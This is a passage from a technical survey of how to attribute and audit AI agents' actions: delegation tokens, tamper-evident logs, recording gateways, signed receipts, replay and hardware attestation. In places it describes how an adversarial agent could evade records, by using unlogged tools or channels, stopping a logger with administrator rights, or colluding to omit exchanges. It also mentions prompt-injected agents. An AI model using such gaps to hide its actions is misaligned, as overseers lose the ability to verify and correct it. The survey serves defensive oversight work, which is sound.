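The first five fields give the issuer, the service the token is for, the person, the permission and the expiry time. The `act` field names D, the current actor, and the `act` inside it names the agent on A, which acted earlier. If there were more agents, the first to act would be the most deeply nested. The document service can log the whole chain, so its own records would connect D's edit to Omar and to the agent on A.

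When the service decides whether to allow the edit, it may consider only the outer fields and the current actor. Jones specifies that earlier actors are there for information, which is sensible because the standard doesn't require a separate signature for each step. The document service has to trust the server that issued the token to have copied the history correctly. If another company's server supplied part of that history, the document service has to trust that server too. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain over several exchanges. They propose six profiles, including some that disclose the full chain, a subset of it or only the current actor.

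The chain can also be missing. The authorisation server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties, and a request without an `actor_token` can produce only impersonation. Even a complete chain identifies Omar and the two agents, but not which of his requests they were working on. If he had asked for two reports, the tokens for both could look alike. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose adding an `audit` field with a trace identifier and a reference to the event that led to the request. They also propose separate delegation records, each naming the two parties, the scope and any limits. Nobody may later remove or reorder these records.

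Token exchange doesn't currently help much with B and C, because the agent reaches B with an SSH key and C with an API key. In a reply on a standards mailing list to a proposal for auditing agents, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on how a chain continues when one hop uses a cookie or an API key. For B, the company could instead use short-lived OpenSSH certificates and put the delegation identifier in the certificate's name, which the server writes to its log.

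### What a shared credential destroys

If an agent logs in with a user's password, the service's log names the user but not the agent. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, warned that investigators then can't determine which of them was responsible. Its members had seen AI assistants at private equity firms access email and SharePoint this way.

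Because of this loss, Omar can't prove that the agent deleted the customers, and if he deleted them himself, he can blame the agent. Similarly, when ten agents share a key, nobody can tell which of them acted. The shared key also removes the attribute that would have distinguished Maya's grant from Omar's, so the non-identifiability result applies in full.

NIST's *Back to the Future* adds that an API key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. People often leave keys in configuration files and logs, so an investigator may have to consider everyone who could have read those files. Short-lived tokens that work only with a private key held by the agent greatly reduce the number of suspects.

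According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities.

A shared key hides who authorised each job, but a gateway can recover some of that information. Suppose the company has one key for C, and only the gateway holds it. C's log shows the same customer for every job, but C returns a job number, which the gateway can store next to the delegation identifier. The company can then match the job exactly to Omar's grant. This works only if the service returns a unique identifier for each job and no agent has a copy of the key.

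Giving each agent its own name may still not be enough. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that standards groups have often blurred the difference between software and one running copy of it. Otsuka and colleagues separate the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that process holds. Thousands of processes can share a configuration, so a log entry with only the agent's product name would not identify a particular run. To attribute the deletions, the company needs to know the running process and its grant of authority. It may also want to know the model if it suspects that other agents built on the same model will make the same mistake.

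### Agent identity standards in 2026

The tools for identifying a running program are fairly mature. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each process a short-lived credential after checking its properties. Otsuka and colleagues rate it as ready for production, but it only establishes which program is calling. They find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but handles long chains poorly.

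| Work | What it could add to a log | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | The process that made the request | In use |
| OAuth token exchange | The person and a chain of agents | Published standard since 2020 |
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | An agent's identity, using existing standards together | Working-group draft |
| Verifiable actor chains | A history that services can validate | Draft |
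| Delegation records | The parties, scope and limits of each grant | Draft, with no working group at the November meeting |

Most of this work goes through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its OAuth working group spent part of the autumn discussing agents, but Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal there does not mean the group has accepted it. There are so many proposals that two unrelated ones are both named AAuth (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*). One would extend OAuth, and the other is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

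Several drafts concern the crossing to D. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing tokens were designed for a single organisation and a few steps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) found no consistent way to represent an actor across token types, or to mark whether it is an AI agent, and proposes one. Until services agree on such details, D's owner might record the chain in a form that the company's tools can't read.

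Auditing is at an earlier stage. In July the IETF declined the first request for a session on it, which Kühlewind (2026) made in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The IETF held the session in November, but its agenda lists it as a preliminary meeting on what a working group might cover. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is also still gathering material. In February it asked, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how a company might identify its agents and which information about an agent is essential.

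Companies have not yet agreed on a common approach, but each can improve its own records without waiting for these drafts. It can give each run a separate short-lived credential, use token exchange with both tokens for its own services, and keep delegation identifiers at its gateway.

It would also reduce privacy. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. A chain of records that links every action to a person could expose all of that to whoever assembles the chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier at an organisation's boundary. D would then see that somebody at the company had authorised the edit, and the company could look up Omar's name if it needed to.

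### Attribution and intent

A delegation identifier shows which grant an action ran under, but not whether the person who issued the grant wanted the action. If D reads a document containing an attacker's instructions and follows them, CIM correctly attributes the result to Omar's grant, because D used Omar's authority. The entry would be the same if D had misunderstood the task or if Omar had asked for that edit.

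A change in an agent's behaviour can be a clue that it is doing something no one authorised. The researchers give the example of an agent asked to summarise the quarter's sales. It reads the sales figures, but then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a breakdown to a large chat channel. They suggest an alarm for when an agent begins a new and sensitive kind of action and no one has extended its authorisation. Such an alarm would justify a check, though an honest agent may have a good reason to open a new table halfway through a task.

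An investigator needs the request itself to judge intent, so Kühlewind and Birkholz would keep records of prompts and approvals alongside those of delegations and actions. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight, three companies' agents handle the booking, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The linked records would show where the request changed, provided each company recorded honestly. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design doesn't solve the case of a service that refuses to do so.

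Approvals are weaker evidence than they seem because, as NIST warns, people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. A grant can also allow more than the person asked for. Maya asked the agent to remove duplicates, but a permission system has no setting for "only real duplicates", so the agent received permission to delete customers. Under the first assignment, all four thousand deletions would correctly appear under Maya's grant and fall within its scope.

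## Records that show tampering and records that are complete

Everything the company now knows about the deletions, from the SSH session to Maya's grant, comes from records. Those records can be incomplete, false when written, or altered later. Each problem can occur without the others, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the other two.

| Property | How B's log could lack it |
|---|---|
| The entry is unaltered | At 17:30 somebody changes "4,600 rows deleted" to "600 rows deleted" |
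| The log is complete | The script deletes rows through a connection that B doesn't log |
| The entry is true | The script deletes 4,600 rows and reports 600 |

Cryptography is very good at exposing the first failure. Exposing the second depends on where the recording takes place and who else keeps a record. To expose the third, the company mostly has to ask who wrote the entry and how they knew.

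### Hash chains and keys that expire

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value, so the value can serve as a fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry also covers the one before. If *c*<sub>*k*</sub> is the content of entry *k* and ‖ means joining two pieces of data,

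*h*<sub>*k*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*k*−1</sub> ‖ *c*<sub>*k*</sub>).

Changing entry 3 changes *h*<sub>3</sub> and therefore every later hash. An auditor who has kept any later hash will find that the log no longer matches it.

In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. An attacker who controls the machine that stores the log can change entry 3 and recompute the rest of the chain, and the result looks as consistent as the original. The attacker can also cut off the end, because the first 90 entries of a 100-entry chain are a valid chain too. To detect either change, the auditor has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the attacker can't reach it.

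Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protect a log on a machine that contacts a trusted server only now and then. If B used their scheme, it would work like this:

1. B and the server agree on a secret key *A*<sub>0</sub> before the first entry.
2. For entry *j*, B uses the key *A*<sub>*j*</sub> to compute a tag over the current hash in the chain. Only someone with the key can produce the right tag.
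3. B computes the next key by hashing the current one, *A*<sub>*j*+1</sub> = *H*(*A*<sub>*j*</sub>), and erases *A*<sub>*j*</sub>.

Hashing works in only one direction, so an attacker who takes over B after entry *t* finds *A*<sub>*t*+1</sub> but can't recover the earlier keys. This property, called forward security, means the attacker can delete old entries but can't forge replacements. The server can compute every key from *A*<sub>0</sub>, so it detects the damage the next time it checks the log. The log also ends with a closing entry, which an attacker can't move earlier without an old key.

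What the agent can do to B's log of the script depends on when it gains administrator rights. Suppose B logs the deletions at 17:01 and the agent gains those rights at 17:05. The agent can then destroy the entries but can't change 4,600 to 600. If it had the rights before it started the script, it could have logged any number. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after a takeover.

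If B has a reliable connection to the server, they recommend sending each entry there immediately. Forward security then matters only for entries B hasn't sent yet, for example during a network failure. They also suggest that machines regularly write each other's latest hash into their own logs. An attacker rewriting B's log would then have to rewrite A's as well.

The server must be trustworthy because it can forge any entry it can check. In an email that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version that uses digital signatures. Outsiders can check a signature without being able to produce one, so these logs are more useful when the reader belongs to another company.

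### Proving one entry among a million

To check an entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to process every later entry up to a hash they trust. A Merkle tree avoids this. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies public logs that use such trees for the certificates that identify websites. Anyone can watch the logs for wrongly issued certificates.

The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash remains, called the root. For a log of seven entries, the tree looks like this:

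```
             root
           /      \
         k          l
       /   \      /   \
      g     h    i     j
     / \   / \  / \    |
     a  b  c  d e  f   |
     1  2  3  4 5  6   7
```

To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the operator sends the auditor the entry and the hashes *c*, *g* and *l*. This is an inclusion proof. The auditor hashes the entry to get *d* and then computes

*h* = *H*(*c* ‖ *d*), *k* = *H*(*g* ‖ *h*), root = *H*(*k* ‖ *l*).

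If the result matches the root the auditor already has, the entry is in the log. (The standard also puts a different prefix before leaves and inner nodes, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof. A million entries need 20 levels, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576 and 2<sup>19</sup> is too small. The proof therefore contains at most 20 hashes, and

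20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

The hashes of all the entries would take up 32 million bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root, *k*, when the log had four entries. The log now has seven, so the operator sends *l*, and the auditor checks that *H*(*k* ‖ *l*) equals the new root. If it does, the first four entries haven't changed, because the new root was computed from the same *k*. Other log sizes can need more hashes, but a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

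### Why readers need an outside witness

These proofs compare a log with a root, but they don't show that every reader has the same root. D's owner could give the company a log in which D edited the report once, and give an outside auditor another in which D never edited it. Both logs could grow properly and produce valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can get around their checks this way, and say users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

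The two readers can discover the deception by comparing roots. If D's owner signed two different roots for a log of the same length, the two signatures prove misconduct. If the lengths differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the owner won't be able to produce. But the company and the auditor may never speak to each other, so they need a witness, an outside party that collects the roots and shows them to every reader. A witness can do this without seeing any log entries.

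Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, use a public blockchain as the witness. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the data the agent relied on
- the versions of the code
- the delegation

It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. The entries form a hash chain, and each batch of 100 also forms a Merkle tree with root *M*<sub>*t*</sub>. The recorder publishes

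*R*<sub>*t*</sub> = *H*(*M*<sub>*t*</sub> ‖ *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

so a missing batch breaks the link to the next. The entries themselves stay private, and the operator can release the key to a single entry without exposing the others.

The threat model is an attacker who takes over the agent's host and then edits, deletes or reorders entries, or shows different histories to different readers. Entries made after the takeover are unprotected, and so are earlier ones made since the last published root. If the agent takes one action a second and a root is published for every 100 entries, up to the last 100 seconds are exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Batches of ten would reduce the exposure to ten seconds and cost $22.95 on the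 cheap network.

Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, about 27 more than the 20.3 that plain logging took in the same test, although the paper describes the full 47.6 as added time. The delay rose to about 30 milliseconds when the recorder finished a batch and signed its root. Each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272. These measurements come mainly from simulated agents, plus 38 events from real coding runs.

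The researchers tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry. Adding Merkle trees caught them at all ten, but only the published roots exposed a forked history. The results seem to overstate the chain's protection, because an attacker who recomputed the later hashes would have escaped detection at every position. An attacker with full control could also recompute Merkle roots that stay on the compromised machine, so protection against such an attacker comes from the copies kept elsewhere.

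The parties may not need a blockchain if they can agree on a witness in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a transparency log or a timestamping service may then be cheaper and simpler. Whichever witness the parties choose holds only hashes, so if the operator loses or withholds the entries, no one can recover them from a published root.

### Recording an action before it runs

Agent Flight Recorder isn't designed to guarantee a complete record. If an action bypasses the recorder, nothing in the log reveals the gap. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tries to prevent such gaps with a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway writes an entry to an append-only store before each action runs, and blocks the action if it can't reach the store.

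The gateway also checks the agent's identity, the scope of its authority, any required approval and whether the action fits the declared task. It can forbid combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. Muruaga tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into each run to simulate a fully compromised model. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 75% to 100% of runs without the gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. But the agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points with the gateway, or by 8.6 when a simulated human could approve actions.

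Muruaga concludes that the audit trail is complete in the sense that "no executed action lacks evidence". To test this, let *X* be the set of executed actions, *G* the actions that pass through the gateway, and *L* the actions with an entry. The rule guarantees that

*X* ∩ *G* ⊆ *L*.

The claim that *X* ⊆ *L* follows from the rule only if *X* ⊆ *G*, meaning every executed action passes through the gateway. Muruaga's design assumes this by making the gateway the only route to the tools. The company can come close to it on A by blocking direct connections and keeping all credentials at the gateway.

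The condition fails on B because the script's deletions don't pass through the gateway. The company would need a second recording point at the database on B, with the same rule that no deletion runs until its entry is safe.

If the gateway writes the entry before passing on the command, the entry can't contain the result. If the gateway crashes after writing the entry but before passing on the command, the log contains an action that never ran. A second entry can record the result, but a crash can prevent that one too. An auditor who finds a request without a result should therefore conclude only that the action may have happened, though for a deletion even an uncertain entry is much better than none.

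The checks took 0.05 milliseconds at the median and 0.24 at the 99th percentile, but Muruaga didn't include the time to write to the evidence store. If the store is on another machine, as it should be, the gateway has to wait for a reply before every action. The agents also stop working whenever the store is down.

Even this arrangement relies on the people who run the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running it in a hardware-protected environment, so outsiders could check that the gateway ran the published code.

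### When the agent reports its own actions

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers. In Zhang's system, PunkGo, agents submit their actions to a small trusted program. The program checks each action against the agent's permissions and a resource budget, holds some for human approval, and adds the accepted ones to a Merkle log.

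Zhang sets out to prove five properties, including completeness, which requires an entry for every action that passes the permission check and is within budget. In a test with 20 submitted actions, all 15 permitted ones had entries. The five forbidden ones had none by design, although an investigator might well want to know what an agent tried to do.

PunkGo's log is "complete" in a narrower sense than the log in Muruaga's design. The agent runs each command itself and then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output to PunkGo, so a command it doesn't report has no entry. PunkGo also checks only the format of a report, so an agent can submit a false one and get a valid Merkle proof for it. Zhang acknowledges this and compares PunkGo with Certificate Transparency, whose logs prove that someone submitted a certificate but not that its contents are correct. The log is still useful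 in a dispute because it proves who claimed what and when.

Zhang suggests comparing the reports with Linux system calls, which the sensors on host A could already record. A process that started without a matching report would reveal an omission.

PunkGo's threat model covers agents without administrator rights. Anyone with those rights could stop the program and rebuild the log, and Zhang leaves that case to future work with trusted hardware. The median time to record an action was 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the system handled about 400 actions a second. With 10,000 entries, a proof was 448 bytes but took 19 milliseconds to produce, because the prototype loads every hash first. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because filling the log took too long. This performance is probably acceptable for one person's agents but not for a large company's.

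### Small gaps add up

Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that pass a recording point. If each action is recorded with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a run of *n* actions has no gaps is

*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Coverage | No gaps in 20 actions | No gaps in 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | Practically zero |
| 95% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
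| 99.95% | 99% | 90% |

The simulated gateway in the study of delegation identifiers covered 80% of calls. At that rate, the record of almost every run of 20 actions would be missing at least one. Even 95% coverage would miss an average of one action in 20.

Gaps in real records are rarely independent, and different kinds of gaps can produce the same coverage percentage. Suppose coverage is 95%. If one agent in 20 has no recorder, 95% of runs have complete records and the rest have none. If instead one tool bypasses the gateway, every use of that tool is missing, however often an auditor samples the other records. An adversarial agent can look for that tool and use it for the actions it wants to hide. A coverage percentage is of little use against such an agent, so the company needs a list of the routes that remain unrecorded.

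### Signed receipts from both sides

One way to find a missing entry is to have the other party to each exchange hold evidence that the entry should exist. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, do this with signed receipts. If the company's gateway and C both used their protocol, submitting the report job would go as follows:

1. The gateway logs that it is sending the request. It attaches a signed statement of the new entry's number and hash.
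2. C checks the statement, logs that it has received the request, and returns a signed statement about its own new entry.
3. The gateway checks C's statement and keeps it.

If C's owner later removes the job from its log, the gateway still has C's signature on a hash that covers the job and everything before it. C's owner can't produce an altered log that matches the hash, and anyone can verify this without trusting the company. C holds the same kind of evidence, so the company can't deny having sent the request. An ordinary job number is weaker evidence, because C hasn't signed it or tied it to the state of a log.

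C might also withhold a receipt. The gateway can't distinguish this from a lost message, so it can only mark C as suspect and send the request again through other machines. C can remove that mark at any time by answering.

Receipts don't help if both sides leave an exchange out of their logs. An adversarial agent on A could send customer data to D through a channel that neither side logs. Neither machine would hold a receipt from the other, and both logs would pass every test described so far. Haeberlen and colleagues' method can detect this collusion only if it affects a message that reaches an honest machine. For example, D might later write something into the report that it couldn't have learned from its logged messages.

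They argue that a fault no honest machine can observe has little practical relevance. That is reasonable for a file-sharing network, where the aim is to keep the service working. It's less convincing for overseeing agents, because a data leak harms customers even if no honest machine ever receives an odd message. To detect the leak, the company needs a record that neither party controls, such as network traffic captured outside A.

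Receipts also cover only messages between machines. The script's deletions on B involve no second machine, unless the database runs on one.

### Witnesses who replay the log

A complete and unaltered log still has to be checked for wrongdoing. PeerReview assigns each machine a few others as witnesses. The witnesses collect the machine's signed statements, request the log entries that connect them, and check that there is only one version of the log. Then they run a trusted copy of the machine's software on the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones. If the outputs differ, the log and the signatures are evidence that anyone can check.

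Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, if a machine breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest machine, every honest machine will eventually either have proof against, or permanently suspect, the culprit or an accomplice. Second, there will never be valid proof against an honest machine, and no honest machine will be permanently suspected.

These guarantees require deterministic software, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Machines must also be unable to forge each other's signatures, and messages must eventually arrive. For each machine, either the machine or one of its witnesses must be honest.

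The last assumption doesn't require many witnesses if a small risk is acceptable. Suppose a network has 1,000 machines, of which at most 10% are faulty, and it chooses nine witnesses at random for each. The chance that all nine are faulty is about 0.1<sup>9</sup>, or one in a billion, for any one machine, and about one in a million across all 1,000. But witnesses who all work for the same company, or run the same model, may fail together, in which case the risk is much higher.

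Eventual detection can also come too late. Haeberlen and colleagues say accountability alone isn't enough where a fault does irreversible damage, such as deleting every copy of a file.

PeerReview requires changes to each program. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues) avoids this by recording a whole virtual machine. The layer beneath the operating system logs all messages and every other unpredictable input, such as a timer interrupt, along with the exact point in the run where each arrived. An auditor can start from the same disk image and repeat the run instruction by instruction. A full audit finds any mismatch between the machine's messages and a correct run of the agreed software, and it never flags a machine that behaved correctly. The auditor doesn't have to trust the machine's owner or the recording layer, because a false log will either contradict the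 signed receipts or fail to replay.

The researchers tried this on the computer game Counterstrike. All 26 cheats they examined would have been detectable, although cheat developers could perhaps have redesigned 22 of them to escape detection. Recording reduced the frame rate by 13% and produced about 148 MB of compressed log an hour. An auditor can save time by replaying only some segments, but will then miss any fault in the others.

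If C ran the report job this way and changed the code or the results, the company could prove it. But the clean-up script would pass the same audit on B, because its faulty rule for duplicates is part of the agreed software. The replay would delete the same four thousand real customers and report no fault.

### Replaying a language model

A language model usually chooses each token, or piece of text, by a random draw, so it seems not to meet the requirement for determinism. How much this matters depends on where the model runs.

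Many agents call a model on a provider's machine. The agent's own machine logs the model's reply like any other incoming message. An auditor can feed the recorded reply to the agent program and check that it made the tool calls the model requested. This would expose an altered agent program or a transcript that shows the wrong command. It wouldn't show that the reply came from the model, so the provider would have to sign the reply. Haeberlen and colleagues have users sign their messages for the same reason.

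To check the model as well, the auditor needs its weights, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the random numbers. Software normally generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed, so recording the seed is enough in principle. The arithmetic also has to match exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The chips that run large models add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests they are handling. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token is then generated from different text. If the auditor requires an exact match, a machine that ran the model correctly can therefore fail the check. Fixing the order of the additions prevents this but can make the model slower.

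Even when a replay matches the log exactly, the operator may have chosen the seed to get a particular answer. Suppose the model proposes deleting records without a backup in one run out of 1,000. An operator who wants that answer can try different seeds, about 1,000 on average, and log only the run that produced it. The replay will succeed because the model does give that answer with that seed. Haeberlen and colleagues describe the general problem: an audit can't verify local inputs, so it accepts any behaviour that some local input could have caused. Requiring the operator to log the prompt first and then use a seed from an outside party would prevent it from choosing the seed.

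If exact replay is impossible, the auditor can still compute how likely the model was to produce each recorded token. A reply full of very unlikely tokens probably didn't come from the model. One unlikely token isn't enough to show this, since a token with a probability of 1% should turn up in about one draw in 100. This test could expose an invented reply, but it would probably miss a small edit. If the model gave both `archive` and `delete` a reasonable probability, somebody could replace one with the other and the reply would still look normal.

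## Proving what software a remote machine ran

The company will believe B's log if it knows that an honest logging program wrote it. A status message from B can't establish that, because malicious software could send the same message. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem and solves it with remote attestation, in which a separate chip reports what the machine loaded. The procedure is for routers and similar devices, but it works much the same way on a server.

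### From power-on to a signed quote

The chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It has at least eight registers, each large enough for one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value *P* with a hash of *P* joined to a new measurement *m*:

*P* ← *H*(*P* ‖ *m*).

A measurement is itself a hash, usually of a piece of software. On B, attestation would go as follows:

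1. When B powers on, trusted startup code hashes the next piece of code and extends a register with the result before running it.
2. Each stage does the same for the one after it. The firmware measures the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the kernel. B also writes each measurement to an event log. This process is called measured boot.
3. Later, a verifier on another machine sends B a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
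4. The TPM signs the register values and the nonce with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed statement is a quote.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the registers from the event log, and confirms that they match the quote.
6. It compares the logged measurements with expected values, which normally come from the software's supplier.

Suppose one register starts at zero and B loads firmware, a boot loader and a kernel with measurements *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃. The register ends up as

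*H*(*H*(*H*(0 ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂) ‖ *m*₃).

This is a hash chain like those in tamper-evident logs, so replacing the kernel changes the result, and no later measurement can practically change it back. Here, though, a chip holds the latest value in a register that even an administrator on B can't rewrite. Restarting B clears the register but also starts the measurements again.

The nonce stops B from sending an old quote, but a compromised machine can still pass the nonce to a healthy one and return the healthy machine's quote. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore require a certificate that ties the signing key to the device's serial number, and the verifier checks that it is connected to that device.

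Once the operating system is running, programs may start in a different order each time, and the order changes the final hash. The verifier then has no single correct value to expect and has to judge each entry in the event log.

### Shielding a program from the machine's operator

A quote shows what a machine loaded, but on a rented machine the provider could still read or change a program's memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) defines a TEE as a processor-isolated region whose code and data are protected even from the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). Recent server processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way. The hardware measures what goes into the TEE and signs a report, so the verifier doesn't have to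 approve everything else on the computer.

The report can also cover what the program did with a particular request. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use this to show that an agent's reply went through a particular guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false content. They put the guardrail in an open-source wrapper inside a TEE. The wrapper passes the user's input *x* to the agent, gets the response *r*, and asks for a report containing the wrapper's measurement *m* and

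*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).

The user compares *m* with the public code and *d* with the messages they sent and received. In tests, this exposed every altered guardrail, report and response. Generating responses and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than without the TEE, and each report added about 0.1 seconds. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical small one that could run the agent without a TEE.

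Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, does something similar with a TPM by including the hash of an agent's action record in the quote. In a small experiment, the verifier accepted a good quote, detected a changed model measurement, and rejected both an old quote and a forged record. The experiment used an emulated TPM and a stand-in for the model's measurement, so it shows that the protocol works but not that real hardware would resist attack. The company could include the latest root of B's log in the same way, so nobody could later present that quote with a different log.

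### Omega, a platform for attested agents

In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to agents whose code, model and tools come from different companies. They assume an attacker controls the cloud provider's hypervisor, operating system, network and storage. Their system, Omega, places many agents in one protected virtual machine and runs their language models on a GPU with similar protection.

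The design divides the virtual machine into three privilege levels. A small monitor at the top measures the software below it during startup. The middle level contains the orchestrator, which starts agents, checks their actions against policies and writes the log. Agents and models run at the bottom, each in its own sandbox. Agents have no direct network access, so every message to a tool or another agent must pass through the orchestrator.

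Omega treats each company's component as untrusted until the component has been measured. Model providers, agent providers and developers put their components in a registry. A user first sends a nonce and receives a signed report on the platform and the GPU. This report also lets the user set up an encrypted connection. When the user submits a task, Omega fetches and measures the components it needs. It then runs the task and returns a report that combines these measurements with those of the user's input, policy and result. Omega saves the measurements of components that don't change, so later tasks are quicker to attest.

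| What Omega attests | When | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and GPU | Once for each user | 8.3 seconds |
| Language model | First use | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | First use | 1.6 seconds |
| User's input and result | Every task | About 0.2 seconds |

Omega logs model requests, tool calls, policy decisions and messages between agents. The log's format makes later changes detectable, and Omega returns the relevant part of the log with each result. The user can therefore check that a genuine copy of Omega wrote the entries.

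On a benchmark of web tasks, Omega took 7% longer per turn than agents in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than agents in containers, a lighter form of isolation. These figures exclude the time to compute measurements. A policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, compared with about 1.67 seconds for a model request. In a separate test with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without the policies and never with them, although stopping one kind of attack depended on the user refusing to confirm a transfer.

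The prototype lacked the hardware separation between the three levels, and Bodea and colleagues tested it without the measured startup. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. The separation would also keep a compromised agent away from the log, but the tests didn't cover that protection. The researchers used a protocol-analysis tool to prove that a valid report means a genuine copy of Omega computed the result, assuming the hardware's own attestation works.

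### What a quote from B tells the monitor on A

Suppose B attests that it loaded an approved image. The image includes a logger that records processes and database changes and sends each entry to another machine. The verifier gets one quote just before the agent logs in and another after the script ends. TPM 2.0 quotes include a count of restarts, so if the counts match, B didn't restart in between.

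The monitor on A can infer that B started with the approved kernel and logging component, and that nobody restarted it with different ones while the script ran. This gives the monitor good reason to believe a log entry showing that the script deleted 4,600 rows, even though the quote itself contains nothing about customers or deletions.

The monitor may also be able to identify the script. Linux can measure each program it launches, and the verifier can compare the script's hash with the text in A's transcript. However, if the agent passes the script to an interpreter such as `bash`, Linux may measure only the interpreter and treat the script as data.

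An adversarial agent with administrator rights could still interfere after startup. If it installed an altered logging program, Linux could measure that program before running it, and the agent couldn't remove the measurement from the TPM without a restart. But the agent could stop the approved program with an ordinary command, or exploit a flaw to change the program's memory. Neither action would necessarily produce an unusual measurement. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checks of running memory from their procedure, so the company should still limit the agent's rights on B and treat a sudden gap in the log as a warning.

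### Why C and D may not attest

Even if C's batch service sent a quote, the company would have no expected values to compare it with, because a hash of an unfamiliar program doesn't reveal what the program does. If the company instead ran the report job in a protected virtual machine rented from C, it would know the correct measurement because it built the image.

D's owner may be able to attest but unwilling to, for security reasons as well as to keep D's workings private. Fedorkow and colleagues note that attestation records can help attackers by revealing which software versions a machine uses. The IETF's draft *RATS Privacy Framework* (June 2026) also covers the risk of a malicious verifier using attestation to extract sensitive data.

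D's owner could reveal less in two ways. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the IETF's general design, which separates the verifier from the party that relies on its result. An outside verifier could therefore examine D's measurements and tell the company only whether they were acceptable. D's owner could also put the agent inside a public wrapper that logs its tool calls, much as Jin and colleagues do with guardrails. The company could then check the wrapper without seeing the agent.

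### From a valid quote to a true record

A valid quote makes B's record of the script trustworthy only if the hardware is sound, the measured code is the code that matters, that code records what it should, and nothing relevant happens outside the attested part.

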